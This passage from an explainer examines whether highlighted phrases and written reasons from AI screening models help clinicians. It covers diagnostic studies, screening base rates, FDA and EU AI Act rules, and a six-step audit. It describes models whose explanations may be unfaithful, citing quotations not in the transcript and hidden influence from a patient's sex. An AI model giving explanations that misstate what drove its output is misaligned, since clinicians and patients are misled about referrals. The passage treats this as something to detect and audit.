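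The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that these heatmaps did reveal that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A faithful explanation therefore protects patients only if the reader notices that the reason is bad and rejects the prediction. A strange phrase in an interview may be easier to notice than a patch on an X-ray, but this trial can't show whether it is.

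### Written explanations

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested explanations in words. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI, and three groups received advice from GPT-4, a model far weaker than those of late 2026, in different formats:

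| Advice from GPT-4 | Accuracy compared with no AI | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the last improvement was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians find and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists went along with wrong diagnoses about as often with these reasons as with almost no explanation. The much worse result for the lists of five isn't directly comparable, because GPT-4's first choice was wrong for 7 of the 20 patients in that format and for 4 with step-by-step reasons, so the groups faced different errors. The researchers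 also counted every matching diagnosis as following the advice, even if the radiologist would have made the same mistake alone.

Part of the 12.2-point gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right for 80% of patients when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. An analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured step-by-step reasons. But when the researchers kept only the patients for whom the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant.

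Errors in the reasons seemed to make little difference to the radiologists. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists in the step-by-step group agreed with it 91% of the time if the reasons were also right and 94% of the time if the reasons contained errors. If radiologists don't react to false medical statements, they are unlikely to notice when a medically sound reason isn't what the model's diagnosis was based on.

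Khanna, Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of adding explanations to AI advice, using 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 medical students. The explanations made both correct and incorrect advice more persuasive. They raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The estimates differ somewhat between versions of the paper, but the pattern is the same.

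Clinicians may be harder to persuade than laypeople. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and people without medical training judged pictures of skin lesions. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* appears to report the results of the same study. Explanations from a language model made laypeople more confident even when the prediction was wrong, and vague reasons often seemed more convincing than specific ones. Clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice, but they did best when they saw only the prediction.

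### Highlighted passages

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a review of highlights. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They then saw an answer from Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak open model, and the passages it cited as support from guidelines or a textbook. The software highlighted the relevant sentences. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the model's answer, and could then change their own.

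Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. How they reacted to the model depended strongly on whether they thought that at least one passage supported it:

| Situation | A passage seemed to support the model | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: changed to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
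| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. This happened even though the highlighting was neutral. Llama marked sentences relevant to the question or any possible answer, without being given the answer it had chosen. Highlights in a screening report are more one-sided, because the model selects them as reasons for its own prediction.

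The result comes from only 48 decisions in which the physician was right and the model was wrong. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad passages at random. A physician who already found the model's answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it, in which case the passage didn't cause the change of mind. No group saw the answers without passages, so the study can't show whether highlights made physicians more or less likely to reject wrong advice. The passages also came from reference works, while a screening model highlights the patient's own words.

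### When explanations help

Some studies found that explanations helped people both accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes one such study of clinicians.

The results may be mixed because explanations help most when they tell readers something they couldn't easily see for themselves. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments outside medicine. In one, people tried to identify deceptive texts, and all three types of explanation, including highlighted words, reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged the sentiment of reviews, and most types of explanation added almost nothing to what they could get from the text. A clinician who has read that a woman wakes at four every morning doesn't need a highlight to recognise a symptom, but highlights might be more useful when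 the symptom appears once in a two-hour interview.

Saving time is therefore a more plausible benefit, though the evidence comes from related tasks:

- Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, analysed data from 15 people who assigned diagnosis codes to hospital notes. A tool based on a small BERT model suggested codes. It cut the median time for long notes by 46%, or about two minutes, but made no significant difference for short notes. Accuracy was slightly higher with the tool, though this could be due to chance.
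- TrialGPT, a system that uses a language model to match patients to clinical trials, reduced screening time by 42.6% in a user study described in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*. Nobody has yet shown that this carries over to routine work.
- *CARE* (2026) tested a tool that marks important sentences missing from an AI summary. Three clinicians had independently marked only about half of the sentences it flagged. They may have overlooked the others or considered them unimportant.

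A screening report that also showed the phrases the model did not use, such as "Work is all right", could help the reviewer by giving some evidence against the referral as well as for it.

Reviewers can also make their own judgement before they see the model's. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* reports that this can reduce overreliance, but the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered first and still abandoned many correct answers. Judging first also requires reading the whole interview, which takes up much of the time that highlights were supposed to save.

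### Why screening makes the problem worse

Most people who take a screening test are healthy, so even a fairly accurate model can produce more false alarms than correct referrals. Suppose a service screens 10,000 people, of whom 5% have depression. The model detects 80% of the people with depression (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of the others (its specificity):

| | Model outputs "refer" | Model outputs "no referral" | Total |
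|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| No depression | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Only 30% of the 1,350 referrals are correct. The other 950 are false alarms, and each comes with phrases that the model highlighted as support. Many of these phrases will sound convincing, because healthy people also sleep badly, lose interest in hobbies and feel worn out. A reviewer who sees three such phrases without the surrounding interview has little reason to reject the referral.

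The medical students' results depended on this mix of correct and wrong advice. Explanations raised their score by 4.3 points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Because 73% of the advice was correct, the net effect was a gain of 1.9 points. If explanations had the same effects on referrals that were only 30% correct, the net effect would be a loss of 2.0 points. The actual loss could be smaller, since reviewers who meet many false alarms may become more sceptical.

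Highlights that make every referral more convincing can still help some patients. Suppose a model flags 950 people without depression and 400 with it. Reviewers without highlights reject 70% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the correct referrals, so they send on 285 people without depression and 360 with it. If highlights lowered these rejection rates to 50% and 5%, reviewers would send on 475 people without depression and 380 with it. Twenty more people would get help, but 190 more would have unnecessary assessments. A service might accept this trade-off when screening for suicide risk but not for mild anxiety.

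If reviewers see only the referrals, highlights cannot help the 100 people the model missed. These people are also hard to find afterwards, because they are among 8,650 people with the output "no referral". A clinician would have to read about 87 of those interviews, on average, to find one missed case.

### What current rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union both want clinicians to understand AI recommendations, but neither the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support nor the EU's AI Act requires a test of whether explanations are faithful.

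#### The United States

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is final but non-binding guidance on which software is excluded from regulation as a medical device. The software has to meet four criteria. The fourth is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

To meet this criterion, the FDA (2026) recommends that developers describe in plain language the inputs, the data behind the algorithm and the results of validation studies. The software should also give relevant information about the individual patient, including whether expected data are missing. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion partly because clinicians can't tell which "key variables" influenced the recommendation.

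Highlights can identify the wrong variables even when they seem to show what influenced the output. If the interviewer's question about therapy caused the referral, for example, a list of symptoms is the wrong explanation. The FDA doesn't ask developers to show that the variables they name influenced the output. It says that they may need usability testing "in some cases", but this could show only that clinicians understand the highlights, not that the highlights are faithful.

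The guidance covers both kinds of harm in the screening example. It warns that people who rely too much on automation may follow incorrect advice or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them.

Many screening tools would count as devices for other reasons. The FDA counts software that diagnoses bronchitis from recordings of coughing or recited sentences as a device, because it analyses a signal. A dementia test that uses voice recordings would probably be a device for the same reason, while one that uses only a written transcript might not be. Tools that patients use themselves are also devices, and so are tools for urgent decisions, which would probably include an alarm for immediate suicide risk. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts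 as time-critical. Devices have to meet further FDA requirements, which this guidance doesn't cover.

#### The European Union

The AI Act's main requirements apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to make human oversight possible, which includes helping the people who oversee the system stay aware of automation bias. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in some decisions that significantly affect them.

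The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of these duties:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, for most of the uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 |

Software that screens for depression would usually be a medical device, so the 2028 date would apply. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

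The amendments leave Article 86 unchanged, and Steptoe, another law firm, notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) that duties the amendments don't address keep their original dates. But Article 86 may have little practical effect until December 2027, when the rules that classify Annex III uses as high-risk start to apply. Even then, many people whom a screening model refers wouldn't have the right in Article 86, because Annex III covers emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general.

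None of these articles specifies how a developer should establish that an explanation is true of the model. There is a good case that Article 13 implies some check, because an unfaithful highlight would lead users to misinterpret the output, although a company could argue that fluent, plausible highlights help users to interpret it.

### How to audit a screening service

A service can run most of the following tests without access to the model's internals. It should first fix the model version, prompt and settings, because changing any of them could change the results. It should then randomly sample the interviews that the model flagged.

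The size of the sample limits what the audit can show. If 40% of 200 interviews fail a test, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{200}} \approx 0.07$$

The true rate is therefore probably between 33% and 47%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,000 interviews. Even if none of the 200 fail, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.5%. With the accuracy assumed above, only about 59 of the 200 people would have depression, so a 40% failure rate among those correct referrals would have a margin of 12 to 13 points.

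#### 1. Locate every quotation

Software should search for each highlighted phrase in the transcript and count near matches separately. It should also record who said the phrase, since a model could quote the interviewer as if the patient had spoken. A person then needs to read a sample of the highlights in context to find symptoms that the patient denied. If the transcript came from speech recognition, that person should also listen to the recording. The text search takes very little computing, so the service can keep running it on every patient's transcript after the audit.

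#### 2. Rerun unchanged interviews

The service should run each interview unchanged about 20 times. If the model outputs "refer" in 11 runs and "no referral" in 9, the referral depends mostly on chance, and no highlight can fully explain it. These runs also show how often the highlights change. Loweimi and colleagues found that they changed often in some of the small models they tested. This variation is the baseline for the next two tests.

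#### 3. Delete highlights and matched random phrases

The next step is to delete the highlighted phrases and measure how much less often the model outputs "refer". The service should repeat this with random phrases of similar length from the same person's answers. Each interview would have twelve versions: the full text, one without the highlighted phrases and ten without random phrases. Running each version 20 times takes 240 runs per interview, or 48,000 for the whole sample. At 2,000 tokens per interview, the model would read about 100 million tokens. A smaller service could use fewer runs per interview and keep the number of interviews high.

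Suppose deleting the highlights lowers the share of "refer" outputs by 12 percentage points on average, and deleting random phrases lowers it by 10. The average difference is 2 points. If that difference has a standard deviation of 30 points across interviews, the margin of error is about 4 points, and the test would provide no evidence that the highlights matter more than other phrases.

Before calling the highlights unfaithful, the service should delete every mention of the highlighted symptoms to check for redundant evidence, and repeat the test by replacing those mentions instead of deleting them.

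#### 4. Edit traits that the explanation doesn't mention

The service should then change things that might affect the prediction but don't appear in the explanation, such as the patient's sex or dialect. Changing a speaker's sex may only require editing a few phrases, such as "my husband" and "as a mother". Dialect is harder because a careless rewrite can change how severe a symptom sounds, so people who speak the dialect should check these edits. The service should also remove text that comes from its own procedure and is likely to give away the answer, such as interviewers' follow-up questions.

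Any edit can change some predictions, so each interview also needs a neutral rewording that keeps the trait the same. The test should include interviews that the model didn't flag, so that it can detect changes in both directions. Suppose that changing men to women in 200 interviews turns 24 outputs from "no referral" to "refer" and 6 the other way. If sex had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 700 times. If the neutral rewording produces no such imbalance, the patient's sex is probably affecting referrals.

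That influence might have a statistical basis, since depression is more common in women. But a reviewer who sees only symptoms can't know that the same words from a man might not have led to a referral. A sample of 200 will miss weaker influences, such as those Arcuschin and colleagues found using thousands of loan applications.

#### 5. Report missed cases separately

Flagged interviews contain no missed cases, and a random sample of 200 unflagged interviews would contain only about two. The service therefore needs to test people whose depression has been confirmed by an independent diagnostic interview. At a sensitivity of 80%, screening would miss about 40 out of 200 such people. A failure rate of 40% among those 40 cases would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the service should publish the number of cases with every percentage.

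Clinicians should read these interviews in full and mark any symptoms, to separate people who described symptoms that the model disregarded from people who said nothing that suggested depression. The service can then edit the first group's interviews and rerun the model. If removing "Work is all right" changes the output to "refer", the model gave too much weight to signs of coping, as Zhu and colleagues suspected of GPT-4.1 Mini.

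#### 6. Test the reviewers

Finally, the service should randomly assign reviewers to see referrals with or without highlights, using a realistic mix in which about 7 in 10 are wrong. It should record how often reviewers reject false alarms, how often they accept correct referrals and how long they take. Average accuracy alone could hide a change in either direction. Chanda and colleagues likewise recommend reporting separate results for cases where the clinician and the system disagree, especially when the system is wrong.

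### What each failure would justify

The right response depends on which test fails:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Some quotations aren't in the transcript | Hide them automatically. If there are many, have the model select numbered sentences and let software copy the text. |
| The prediction often changes between identical runs | Mark the result as uncertain and have a clinician read the whole interview. |
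| Deleting highlights has no more effect than deleting random phrases | Relabel the highlights "passages to read" and stop presenting them as the model's reasons. |
| An unmentioned trait changes referrals | Stop using the model for the affected groups until a new test shows that the problem is fixed. |
| The model misses many people who described symptoms | Lower the threshold for referral, or give everyone a standard questionnaire as well. |
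| Reviewers reject fewer false alarms with highlights, without a benefit that justifies it | Remove the highlights, or show them only after reviewers have recorded their own judgement. |

Relabelling the highlights as a reading aid is reasonable when the phrases are grounded and clinicians find them useful, because a reading aid doesn't have to show how the model works. It is less suitable if the model has been selecting only evidence for its own prediction, in which case the service should also show passages that count against the referral.

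But a new label may not change how reviewers behave. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues saw neutral highlights and still often deferred to wrong answers that seemed supported. A service that relabels its highlights should repeat the reviewer test, and remove the highlights if reviewers still accept too many false alarms.
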